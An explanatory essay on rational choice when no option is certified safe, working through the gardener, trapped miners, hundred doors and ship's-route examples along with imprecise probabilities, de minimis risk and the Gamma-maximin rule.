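# Rational choice when no available option can be shown to be safe

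## What it means that no option is certified as safe

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results depend on facts the agent does not know. Some of its hardest problems are choices in which the evidence does not certify any option as safe. Such choices arise in medicine, engineering and public policy. *Duty and Doubt*, by the philosopher Lazar, starts with a small example, a plant with yellowing leaves. Too much water and too little cause much the same symptoms. Watering the plant will save it if it is dry but hasten its death if it is waterlogged, and withholding water will do the reverse. The plant weakens while the gardener waits for clearer signs, and it dies if the gardener does nothing.

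Only the gardener suffers if the plant dies, but other choices have the same structure and far higher stakes. Lazar mentions Australian fire services, which burn off vegetation to protect towns and have sometimes started the kind of fires they were trying to prevent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) describes a patient at risk of illness. Aggressive treatment may prevent the illness but may also cause side effects, while surveillance avoids the side effects but the illness may develop.

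### Safe, unsafe and undecided

An *option* is anything the agent can do, including waiting, testing further or doing nothing. A *safety standard* is a limit on risk, fixed in advance, that an option must meet to count as safe. Suppose the gardener sets hers at a 20 per cent chance of losing the plant. She doesn't know the cause of the trouble, but she knows how risky each option would be under each possible cause. The figures below are invented, and they give the untouched plant some chance of surviving, whereas in Lazar's story it dies.

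| Option | Chance of losing the plant if it has had too much water | Chance of losing the plant if it has had too little |
|---|---|---|
| Water less | 10% | 90% |
| Water more | 90% | 10% |
| Wait a week for clearer signs, then treat | 40% | 40% |
| Do nothing | 70% | 70% |

An option is *certified safe* if it meets the standard on every reading the evidence allows, *shown unsafe* if it fails on every such reading, and *undecided* if it meets the standard on some readings and fails on others. If the gardener can't rule out either cause, watering less and watering more are both undecided. Waiting and doing nothing fail whatever the cause, so both are shown unsafe, and no option in the table is certified safe.

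"Not shown to be safe" therefore covers two different situations, which people often confuse. A related mistake is well known in medical statistics. Altman and Bland, in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), complained that readers of clinical trials misinterpret results that fall short of statistical significance. Alderson (2004), in an editorial with the same title, explained that a study that finds no significant difference between treatments may have been too small to rule out an important one.

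If a drug causes a serious reaction at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no reaction in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, so a trial of *n* patients with no reactions can exclude only rates above about 3/*n* at the usual 95 per cent level. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the safety standard is one serious reaction per 1,000 patients, a trial of 300 patients with no reactions leaves the drug undecided, because the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100. Certifying the drug would take about 3,000 patients without a reaction. But the small trial gives no ground for calling the drug unsafe either, and a regulator who did so would be making the same error as one who called it safe.

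The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any reactions that occurred, so a count of zero is weak evidence of safety if researchers did not search carefully. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) point out in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* that researchers find substantially more harm with active surveillance and checklists than with passive methods, and that many trials exclude the patients whom the treatment is most likely to hurt.

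### Expected loss

A safety standard compares each option with a fixed limit. To compare options with one another, decision theorists usually use *expected loss*, which is an option's average loss weighted by the probabilities of the possible states. A state is a way the world might be. In the gardener's case, each of the two possible causes is a state.

Suppose the plant is worth $200 and the gardener puts the probability of overwatering at 70%. If she waters less, the chance of losing the plant is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%, so the expected loss is $68. The same calculation gives $132 for watering more, $80 for waiting and $140 for doing nothing, so watering less has the lowest expected loss.

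At even odds, the expected losses become $100 for either treatment, $80 for waiting and $140 for doing nothing. Waiting now has the lowest expected loss, although it breaches the gardener's standard whatever the cause. An option shown to be unsafe can therefore still be the least bad on average.

The losses need not be in money, but the sizes of the differences between them must be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why a ranking is not enough, using utilities (gains) instead of losses. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble comes out ahead. But if the numbers express only an order, the 5 can be replaced with a 10 because the order stays the same. The second gamble then averages 5 and comes out ahead.

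Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure how much more a person prefers one outcome to another. Someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, says what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be just as good as Bangkok for certain. If the answer is a three-quarters chance, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1, because ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

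### Why the evidence may support only a range

The calculation assumed the 70 per cent without evidence, and this lack of evidence is often the real difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has seen the other tossed, and it may be biased to any degree. A person who must give a single probability of heads will say one half for both coins, despite having evidence only about the first.

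Many philosophers and statisticians therefore represent the state of the evidence by the set of *admissible probabilities*, those that the evidence does not exclude. This set contains one half and little else for the familiar coin, and runs from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin. Intermediate cases are common. If an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, the probability of drawing red is exactly one third, but the probability of drawing blue may be anywhere from 0 to two thirds. The set also preserves the known link between blue and yellow, because their probabilities add up to two thirds in every admissible assignment.

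More data may not shrink the range to a point. Manski explains why in his work on what econometricians call partial identification. Suppose researchers give a drug to a large group, trace 80 per cent of the patients afterwards, and find that 5 per cent of those they traced suffered harm. The traced patients who suffered harm make up 4 per cent of the whole group (0.8 × 5%). Anywhere from none to all of the missing 20 per cent may also have suffered harm, so the rate for the whole group lies between 4 and 24 per cent. The width of the range equals the share of patients who went missing, so a trial ten times as large with the same share missing would leave it just as wide.

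Researchers commonly avoid this problem by assuming that the missing patients resemble the others, which yields a rate of 5 per cent. If the safety standard is 10 per cent, the drug is then certified as safe, but only because of that assumption. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range of possible values. In one of his examples, the records of three clinicians, taken separately, place the probability of a patient's survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true probability can be assumed to be the same for all three clinicians, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

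Some people reject sets of probabilities and argue that single probabilities can still distinguish the two coins. One more toss hardly changes an opinion based on a hundred tosses, but it changes an opinion about the unfamiliar coin a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but notes that the difference does not explain why it might be reasonable to prefer a bet on the familiar coin.

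Another reply is that a person without evidence should spread probability evenly over the possibilities, but what counts as even depends on how one describes them. Climate scientists can describe the ice in a cloud by how fast it falls or by how long it stays up. Each quantity is the inverse of the other, so an even spread over one is an uneven spread over the other. Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a clear-headed person can refuse to name a number after judging that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. This seems the better view for safety evidence with gaps like those in the drug trial, where no fact about the traced patients favours 5 per cent over 15.

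Choosing is harder when a probability is known only as a range. Suppose the gardener can say only that the probability of overwatering is between 10 and 90 per cent. Watering less is best if the true probability is above 62.5 per cent, watering more is best if it is below 37.5 per cent, and waiting is best in between. Each of these three options, out of her four, is therefore best for some probability in the range.

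Better evidence may not help her find a safe option, either. With the range at 10 to 90 per cent, watering less carries a risk of between 18 and 82 per cent, so she can't tell whether it is within her limit of 20. If she learns enough to narrow the range to between 30 and 70 per cent, the risk lies between 34 and 66 per cent, which shows that watering less is unsafe. The same holds for watering more, so every option she has is now shown to be unsafe.

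### Belief, choice and blame

What to believe about each option, which option to choose, and whether anyone may be blamed for the choice are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Medical practice sometimes conflates deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. Researchers who compare a new treatment with an established one often test the hypothesis that the two work equally well, and recommend the established treatment unless the test rejects it. By convention they accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that does not exist and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing one that does. Manski objects that these percentages are set without regard to how much patients lose from each kind of error. He adds that a decision maker left with several hypotheses need not accept any of them. The decision maker can compare the options across all the remaining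 hypotheses by using a *decision rule*, a procedure that determines which options are permitted given the losses and the admissible probabilities.

Lazar distinguishes objective from subjective permissibility. If the wind is going to turn towards the town this afternoon, starting a protective burn this morning is objectively wrong. But if nobody has reason to expect the change, starting the burn may still be subjectively permissible, meaning permissible given the imperfect information available. Rational choice under uncertainty concerns subjective permissibility, so the outcome alone does not prove that a choice was good or bad.

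Whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether they chose well. A fire chief who never looks at the forecast deserves criticism even if the forecast was favourable and the town came to no harm. A chief who chooses badly after two nights without sleep may have an excuse. Lazar holds that even a permissible choice can wrong others, and that the person who made it may then owe them an apology or reparation.

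### The puzzle

The rule "choose only what is certified as safe" works well enough when at least one option passes, and a limit fixed in advance is hard to bend when somebody badly wants a particular answer. None of the gardener's options passes, so the rule forbids all four in the table, yet she will still do one of them. If she takes the rule to mean that she should leave the plant alone, she has chosen to do nothing, which had the highest expected loss both at 70 per cent and at even odds.

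Three plausible claims cannot all be true: an agent may take only options certified as safe, sometimes no option is certified, and an agent always has at least one permissible option. One response is to exempt inaction from certification, as some versions of the precautionary principle do, but a gardener can kill a plant by neglecting it as well as by overwatering it. Another is to give up the third claim and say that the gardener does wrong whatever she does, but she would still want to know which option is less wrong.

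AI developers now face this kind of choice when tests cannot rule out that a new model has dangerous abilities. They must still release the model, restrict it or hold it back, and even holding it back can carry risks.

The first claim is the most natural one to give up. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that problems of acceptable risk are choices between alternatives, so no single number can express the risk a society should accept. On this view, a 40 per cent chance of losing the plant may be unacceptable when a safer option exists and acceptable when none does. The difficulty then lies in comparing the options. Fischhoff and colleagues found that the outcome of many such decisions depends on how people define the problem, including which options they consider at all, and that no method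 of choosing between risky alternatives is free of value judgements. If the gardener had left waiting off her list, she would have faced a different choice, even with the same plant and the same evidence.

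## The trapped miners: can it be rational to choose an option one believes is unsafe?

Rescuers must decide how to protect ten miners from a flood. The miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody at the surface knows which. There are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in, everyone lives. If they block the other one, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the miner lowest down drowns.

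The example goes back to Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980), and the philosopher Derek Parfit made it familiar. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) does not specify the odds, while Shaffer's later retelling makes the miners equally likely to be in either shaft. At even odds, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if the miners are in B | Expected deaths | Chance that somebody dies |
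|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Suppose the safety standard is that nobody dies. Blocking shaft A meets the standard if the miners are there and fails it if they are not, so its safety is undecided. The same is true of blocking shaft B. Blocking neither shaft fails the standard wherever the miners are, so it is the only option shown to be unsafe. It is still the best of the three, which Kolodny and MacFarlane take as obvious. They think most reasonable moral theories would support this choice, including those that don't judge acts by their outcomes alone, though they allow that some extreme views might not.

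The last two columns of the table rank the options in opposite orders, because one death breaches the standard just as ten deaths do. Rescuers who tried to minimise the chance of a breach would block a shaft, and would lose an average of five miners per flood instead of one. Blocking neither shaft would meet a looser limit of one death, but only because it happens to kill exactly one miner. If it killed three, it would breach the looser limit and still be the best option. It would stop being the best only if it killed more than five, the average for blocking a shaft, so a limit set without considering the alternatives can't rank them.

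Blocking neither shaft, which loses one miner, can be the best choice even when the odds aren't even. If *p* is the probability that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A leads to 10(1 − *p*) expected deaths and blocking B leads to 10*p*. Blocking A is better than losing one miner only if *p* is above 0.9, and blocking B only if *p* is below 0.1. The rescuers can therefore decide with a very rough idea of the odds, unlike the gardener, for whom three different options were best in different parts of the same range.

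Even the miners would mostly agree with blocking neither shaft. A miner who doesn't know how high up the shaft he is has a one in ten chance of dying if the rescuers block neither, and a one in two chance if they block one. The exception is the lowest miner, if he knows he is the lowest, because he is certain to die if they block neither but has an even chance of surviving if they block one. If Lazar is right that a permissible choice can still wrong somebody, the lowest miner is the person most likely to be wronged.

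### Choosing what is certainly not the best

The rescuers also know that blocking neither shaft isn't the best option, since blocking the shaft the miners are in would save them all. This is a problem for the view that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. G. E. Moore defended that view by arguing that people may be justified in saying they ought to do an act if it is probably the best. But blocking neither has no chance of being the best.

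Kolodny and MacFarlane give a second example, a driver approaching a blind junction on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably the best option given all the facts, but the driver should still slow down. If the worst that could happen were a splash from a puddle, speeding through might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. Here too, as Allan Gibbard pointed out, a ranking of the outcomes is not enough to determine what the driver should do.

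Frank Jackson (1991) made a similar point with a doctor and three drugs. Her patient has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, although she knows one of the others is better.

However, the doctor has a safe option in drug A, if a safe treatment is one that won't kill the patient. A doctor who chose only what was certified as safe would therefore choose correctly. The rescuers have no safe option, so their case is harder for anyone who thinks that a rational choice requires one.

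The rescuers shouldn't conclude that they ought to block one of the shafts, although each step of the following argument looks sound. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block one shaft or the other. One could avoid this conclusion by changing the first premise to "if the rescuers *know* that the miners are in A", and likewise for B, but Kolodny and MacFarlane find the original premises perfectly natural to accept. They conclude instead that *modus ponens*, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is not valid for every conditional. Roughly, we judge what the rescuers ought to do "if the miners are in A" as though we had that information, and the rescuers don't have it. Whether or not one accepts this radical solution, an agent can't work out the best act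 for each possible state and conclude that one of those acts must be right.

New evidence can change what the rescuers should do without showing where the miners are. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who understands how water moves through the mine. He knows that if both shafts stay open, a clay wall will collapse, sealing off A and flooding B, and that sandbags at A will eventually give way and let half the water into each shaft. On his evidence, exactly one miner will die if the rescuers block A, so he would be right to correct them, even though he still knows of no option that will save everyone.

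### One hundred doors

The rescuers' best option is certain to kill somebody. In other cases, each option is only very likely to be dangerous. For example, a woman in a building that is filling with gas faces a hundred identical doors. One leads outside and the other ninety-nine lead to her death, so each door is 99 per cent likely to be unsafe. She will also die if she stays.

Suppose she may believe anything that is at least 95 per cent probable. She may then believe that door 1 is unsafe, that door 2 is unsafe, and so on up to door 100. Together, these beliefs imply that every door is unsafe, which she knows to be false. This is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg set out in 1961. The probability that the first *k* doors are all unsafe is 1 − *k*/100, which is 95 per cent for five doors, 94 per cent for six and zero for all hundred. Each belief has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong,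 and over all hundred doors these chances add up to certainty that one belief is wrong.

"None of the doors is safe" can therefore mean that each door, taken alone, fails her standard, which is true, or that every door is deadly, which is false. The difference affects what she should do. If every door were deadly, opening one would be no better than staying where she is. Because one door is safe, opening a door raises her chance of survival from zero to 1 per cent. Learning that fifty particular doors are deadly would double that chance to 2 per cent, but she would see no point in finding out if she were convinced that they all were. Anyone who reports that no option is safe should say which meaning they intend.

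### Could every choice be irrational?

Some philosophers would say that a person in this position acts irrationally whatever she does. Cubitt (2009), in *On the Possibility of Rational Dilemmas*, asks whether the requirements of rationality can conflict so that an agent cannot meet them all. The logician Priest argued in 2002 that such dilemmas exist and returned to them in a 2022 chapter. Michael Slote has also defended the view that they exist. This view has some appeal here, because rescuers who block neither shaft let a man drown whom they might have saved, and nothing guarantees that every predicament has an acceptable option.

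The principle that "ought" implies "can" does not by itself rule out dilemmas, though it is a common objection to them. On this principle, nobody can be required to do the impossible, and the rescuers can't avoid all three of their options. But suppose that rationality requires them not to block A, not to block B and not to leave both open. They can obey any one of these requirements. Only a requirement to obey all three at once would be impossible to meet, and it follows only if separate requirements combine into one. A defender of dilemmas can deny that they do, much as the woman can believe of each door that it is unsafe without believing that all of them are.

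A better objection is that the miners' case offers no good reason to accept the conflicting requirements. These requirements come from a rule against taking any option that may kill somebody, and the case is evidence against that rule. Dilemmas are more convincing when no option is best. Suppose someone can name any whole number and will get that many days of good health. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better. The rescuers, however, have three options, and one is better than the other two.

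A defender of dilemmas may reply that blocking neither shaft is still irrational, only less so than the alternatives. If he then advises the rescuers to take the least irrational option, he gives the same advice as someone who calls it rational. The two disagree only about whether the rescuers deserve criticism for their reasoning, and it is hard to see what the rescuers should have done differently. They may regret the death, but that does not mean they reasoned badly.

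### An option that nothing beats

If rationality is comparative, the rescuers are rationally permitted to block neither shaft because the other options are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preference as a relation between options and notes that, without further assumptions, an option has no absolute utility. Under orthodox decision theory, as Lazar summarises it, an agent may take an option only if no alternative has greater expected utility. The certainty of a death counts against blocking neither shaft, but the calculation already includes it as one expected death, compared with five for blocking either shaft.

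This approach always permits at least one option if there are finitely many options and the agent's preferences don't run in a circle. She can start with any option, move to a better one if there is one, and repeat. She never returns to an option she has left, so she must eventually stop at one that no other option is better than.

When an agent can't compare some of her options, whether she faces a dilemma can depend on how the rule for choosing is worded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is questionable whether anyone must be able to rank making two more people literate against enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. If an agent can't rank them, a rule that permits only options at least as good as every other forbids both, while a rule that permits any option that no other beats allows her to choose either.

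Preferences that run in a circle would be a more serious problem. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. She might prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, so whichever car she has, she would prefer another. The traditional objection is that she could be exploited. Starting with A, she would trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little extra to get A back. The philosopher John Broome would add that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which other car it is compared with. The rescuers don't have this problem, because they compare all their options by the number of lives lost.

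The comparative view doesn't excuse people who caused their own predicament, though it can seem to. Suppose the mine's owner refused to pay for a second load of sandbags, which would have allowed the rescuers to block both shafts and save everyone. He can't excuse the death by saying that the rescuers took the best remaining option. On the comparative view, his earlier refusal was wrong because he had a better alternative at the time. The rescuers may still be right to block neither shaft.

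A safety standard is still useful even though it can't rank the options. If the best available option fails to meet the standard, that is a reason to look for others while there is time, perhaps by sending for more sandbags. Agents who only compare the options in front of them could easily miss this reason.

### Acting on what one knows

Another worry is that the rescuers act without knowing what they need to know. Hawthorne and Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that a person should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if she knows it. They imagine a man with one ticket in a lottery of 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Somebody offers him a cent for it. He reasons that he will lose, so the ticket will bring him nothing and he should take the cent. This is absurd, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Yet his premise that he will lose is 99.99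 per cent probable. According to Hawthorne and Stanley, the most natural explanation of why his reasoning fails is that he doesn't know he will lose.

Hawthorne and Stanley also hold that a doctor who uses a needle without knowing it to be safe is negligent on the face of it, even if the needle turns out to be clean. If this view were applied strictly, the rescuers and the woman at the doors would be at fault whatever they chose, because they don't know of any safe option. But Hawthorne and Stanley allow people to act on known chances. A walker may take an umbrella because she knows that rain is reasonably likely, without knowing that it will rain. A doctor may perform an operation that could kill the patient if the risk is worth taking. But if he operates on the grounds that the patient will not die, he does the right thing for a bad reason.

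The rescuers know that one miner will die if they block neither shaft, and that blocking a shaft is as likely to kill ten as to save ten. They may act on both facts. The doctor with the needle is in a different position if he could have used one he knew to be clean.

This view also helps with the hundred doors. The woman doesn't know that door 1 is unsafe, or that door 2 is, so she has no separate pieces of knowledge that together imply something false. She does know that each door has a 1 per cent chance of leading outside.

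Schwarz objects that people usually don't know the objective chances and have to rely on how confident they are. But Hawthorne and Stanley use "chance" to mean the probability of something given everything the person knows. If a driver asks five people the way to a restaurant and three say it is to the left, she knows what they told her and may turn left because of it.

It is less clear that such knowledge explains why her choice is rational. *Two Ways to Put Knowledge First* recommends keeping the rule about reasons but giving up the claim that a person's knowledge determines what it is rational for her to do. That seems safer. The rule about reasons determines which facts the rescuers may reason from, but they still have to compare one death with five. Similarly, someone who knows only that a probability lies within some range may treat that range as a reason, but she needs another rule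 to choose what to do.

### Picking when the reasons run out

Every door offers the woman the same 1 per cent chance, so she has a reason to open one but no reason to open any particular one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed such cases in a 1977 paper, "Picking and Choosing". As Sunstein recalls in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they said that a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which alternative she takes, and picks when there are no such differences. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of identical sweets. The guest would rather have a sweet than none, but doesn't prefer any one sweet to another.

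Buridan's ass, the traditional illustration of a choice between absolutely indifferent things, stands hungry between two equal piles of hay. It has an excellent reason to eat, and it doesn't need a reason to prefer one pile to the other. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* (2012) also defends choosing without a sufficient reason as perfectly reasonable. Leibniz thought such a choice was impossible, because a choice must have a reason. According to *The Concept of Picking*, a person who picks falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, so picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing. The woman's justification for picking is that she will die if she keeps looking for a reason.

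Picking is more common than the stock examples suggest. In a review of *Normal Rationality* (2017), a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's papers, Pettigrew explains that the differences between options may not affect their value, or the person deciding may not know what they are. People often adopt a policy for such cases, such as always taking the left-hand tin of soup from the shelf. A shopper can adopt almost any policy, but a court needs good reasons for its own, because breaking ties haphazardly would be unjust to defendants. The presumption of innocence is such a policy, and it also settles where the burden of proof lies.

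The main danger is picking too early. Blocking A and blocking B tie at five expected deaths, but the rescuers shouldn't toss a coin between them, because blocking neither is better than blocking either one. And in some apparent ties, the chooser can't compare the options. If one of the hundred doors came with a dollar, the woman would have a reason to prefer it. But an extra dollar would rarely settle the matter for someone torn between two careers, which suggests that she can't rank them rather than that she finds them equally good. She may have to pick in the end, but unlike the guest with the sweets, she could be helped by more thought or information.

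### Risks that one may ignore

So far the agent has had to take every risk into account, however small. That can make every option look unsafe. If the standard is no risk of killing anyone, nobody may drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, because any drive might end in a fatal accident. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes a way to ignore some risks. (A *de minimis* risk is one small enough to leave out of a decision.)

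He is motivated partly by the belief that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as an innocent person's death. Expected utility theory can capture this by treating the death as infinitely bad. But then every act with any chance of causing a death is also infinitely bad, which rules out the drive to the pharmacy. The rescuers would also have no basis for choosing between one certain death and an even chance of ten deaths, because both would be infinitely bad.

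The obvious remedy, ignoring any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, would give results that depend on how one describes the outcomes, as Smith points out. Suppose a wall has one chance in 10,000 of containing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown, and the threshold is one in 15,000. Someone who lists "asbestos dust" as one outcome of drilling must consider it, but someone who lists blue dust and brown dust separately, at one in 20,000 each, may ignore both. The problem is worse in the case of the hundred doors. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the woman could ignore the possibility that door 1 is the safe one, and do the same for every other door, which would leave her with no possibilities to consider.

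Smith also objects that a threshold would excuse what he calls a death lottery, in which someone draws a ticket at random and an innocent person dies if it is the one marked ticket. With enough tickets, the probability of a death would fall below any threshold, yet anyone thinking of running such a lottery ought to consider the possible death.

Smith's alternative is to sort risks by how abnormal they are, meaning how much special explanation they would need given the agent's evidence. If a short drive ends in a death, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. If the marked ticket comes up, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to come up. Smith assigns degree 0 to the most normal outcomes and higher degrees to less normal ones. The agent may ignore outcomes above a chosen degree and calculate expected utility over the rest,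 using ordinary probabilities.

The degree of "X or Y" is the lower of the degrees of X and Y, so nobody may ignore any outcome of a fair lottery. Because some ticket must be drawn, the claim "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or ...", which lists every ticket, has degree 0. At least one ticket must therefore have degree 0, and since all the tickets are equally normal, they all do.

Smith's proposal does not help the rescuers. It would not be abnormal for the miners to be in A or in B, so the rescuers must consider both, and the expected deaths are still 5, 5 and 1. The woman must likewise consider every door. When every option carries a serious risk that the evidence leaves open, the proposal neither makes an option safe nor changes their ranking. It can only exclude from consideration far-fetched dangers, such as a freak accident on the way to the pharmacy, which would otherwise make every option fail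 a strict standard.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject thresholds for ignoring risks, arguing that any such threshold either requires people to ignore risks that matter or is unusable for ordinary people with limited information. They later objected to Smith's version of the principle, arguing that high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are abnormal in building materials but too dangerous to ignore. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that a high level in a particular batch is not abnormal just because the average level is low, though it would be if thorough tests had come back clear. On his account, people may not ignore the radon merely because no one has tested for it. He accepts that they may ignore some catastrophic outcomes, such as a nuclear war set off when someone's trip to the shops delays a diplomat.

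Smith leaves one difficulty unsolved. Suppose twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will fall if any of them fails. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that the roof falls is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Abnormality doesn't add up in this way. If the failure of each support is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the collapse of the roof. A stricter threshold for such cases would avoid this, but Smith concedes that it looks ad hoc. He also stresses that people are always free to count a risk they may ignore. This is too lenient for somebody thinking of moving in under that roof, because she ought to count an 18 per cent chance of collapse.

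## The captain's three routes: what each decision rule recommends

The rescuers at the mine needed only a rough idea of the odds, because blocking neither shaft was best at any probability between 10 and 90 per cent. A ship's captain with a storm near her course may need a more precise estimate. The storm is either in the strait ahead or elsewhere. She can sail through the strait, go round the islands, or anchor in a bay until the weather clears. Going round uses extra fuel, and the sea there is rougher if the storm is in the strait. The bay is sheltered from the strait but open on its other side, so the outcome of anchoring is worse if the storm is elsewhere.

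Let *p* be the probability that the storm is in the strait. The forecasts are consistent with any value of *p* from 0.1 to 0.6 and give no reason to favour one over another. The losses below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| Option | Loss if the storm is elsewhere | Loss if the storm is in the strait | Expected loss | Range of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail the strait | 0 | 100 | 100*p* | 10 to 60 |
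| Go round | 36 | 54 | 36 + 18*p* | 37.8 to 46.8 |
| Anchor | 50 | 30 | 50 − 20*p* | 38 to 48 |

Suppose the ship's owner counts an option as safe if its expected loss is no more than 5. All three options exceed that limit at every admissible value of *p*, so they are all shown unsafe. If the owner raises the limit to 15, the strait passes only when *p* is 0.15 or lower, so it becomes undecided, while the other two are still shown unsafe. This doesn't make the strait the safest choice, because its expected loss may be anywhere from 10 to 60, and 60 is more than either alternative can reach.

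Decision theorists have proposed many rules for choices like this one. The captain can apply them whatever limit the owner sets, because they use only the losses and the admissible probabilities.

### Settling on a single probability

The simplest rule is to pick one value of *p* and minimise expected loss. At 0.35, the middle of the range, the expected losses are 35 for the strait, 42.3 for going round and 43 for anchoring, so the captain should sail the strait. At 0.5 they are 50, 45 and 40, so she should anchor. The best choice switches from the strait to anchoring when *p* passes 5/12, or about 0.417.

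Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls people "strict Bayesians" if they think an ideally rational agent always has a single probability. They accept that she may be unable to say what it is, but they think she should choose as though she had one and use the same one in every choice. This view is attractive because it makes her choices consistent. For example, if she prefers the strait to anchoring when only those two are available, she won't anchor when a third route opens.

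But the forecasts support 0.5 and 0.35 equally well. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) illustrates this problem with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. One bet is best if the probability is below 40 per cent, another if it is between 40 and 67 per cent, and a third if it is higher. Someone who settles on one probability without evidence for it has, in effect, picked the bet arbitrarily.

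Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is the classic argument that people may sensibly refuse to settle on a single probability. Like the urn of marbles mentioned earlier, Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 of two other colours, here black and yellow, in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. Many of the same people prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, but the second implies that black is more likely, because yellow pays under both of the bets being compared.

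These people seem to prefer bets with known chances. They know the exact chances of red and of "black or yellow", but not those of black or of "red or yellow". Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that many reasonable people choose in this way deliberately, and that their choices follow a simple rule even though they do not maximise expected utility under any probabilities. (The axioms in the title are the conditions on preferences from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory.)

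A strict Bayesian can answer that these people are making a mistake, as people often do with probabilities. The urn example is persuasive because many of them stand by their choices after someone explains the conflict. But their choices can't show which rule should replace the single probability, because several rules lead to the same bets.

### Preparing for the worst admissible probability

A cautious captain can judge each option by its highest expected loss over the admissible probabilities. If *L*(*a*, *p*) is the expected loss of option *a* at probability *p*, she chooses the option that minimises

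max *L*(*a*, *p*), where *p* runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

This rule is called *Gamma-maximin*. "Maximin" comes from problems about gains, where one maximises the minimum expected gain, and "Gamma" is a common label for the set of admissible probabilities. The highest expected losses are 60 for the strait, 46.8 for going round and 48 for anchoring, so under this rule the captain should go round.

The main argument for the rule is that it offers a guarantee. If the captain goes round, her expected loss is at most 46.8 at every admissible probability, and every other option has a higher maximum. Troffaes compares the rule to a game against an opponent who picks the probability that is worst for the player. The weather is not an opponent, so the comparison alone gives the captain little reason to adopt the rule. But she may have to answer to an owner who will ask how bad things could have been on the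 evidence she had.

Gamma-maximin is also the natural extension of a safety standard. If the owner raised the limit from 5 until an option could be certified safe, the first to qualify would be going round, whose highest expected loss is 46.8. A captain who thinks in terms of certification but has no certified option might therefore arrive at Gamma-maximin without having heard of it.

The rule differs from planning for the worst state of the world, which Abraham Wald proposed for choices made in complete ignorance. The worst actual losses are 100, 54 and 50, so Wald's rule recommends anchoring. Troffaes notes that the two rules agree when every probability from 0 to 1 is admissible. The evidence that *p* is no higher than 0.6 matters here because it reduces the threat of a storm in the strait, the case in which anchoring does best.

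Gamma-maximin accounts for the choices that Ellsberg described. The lowest expected gain is $33 for red and $0 for black. For "black or yellow" it is $67, and for "red or yellow" it is $33.

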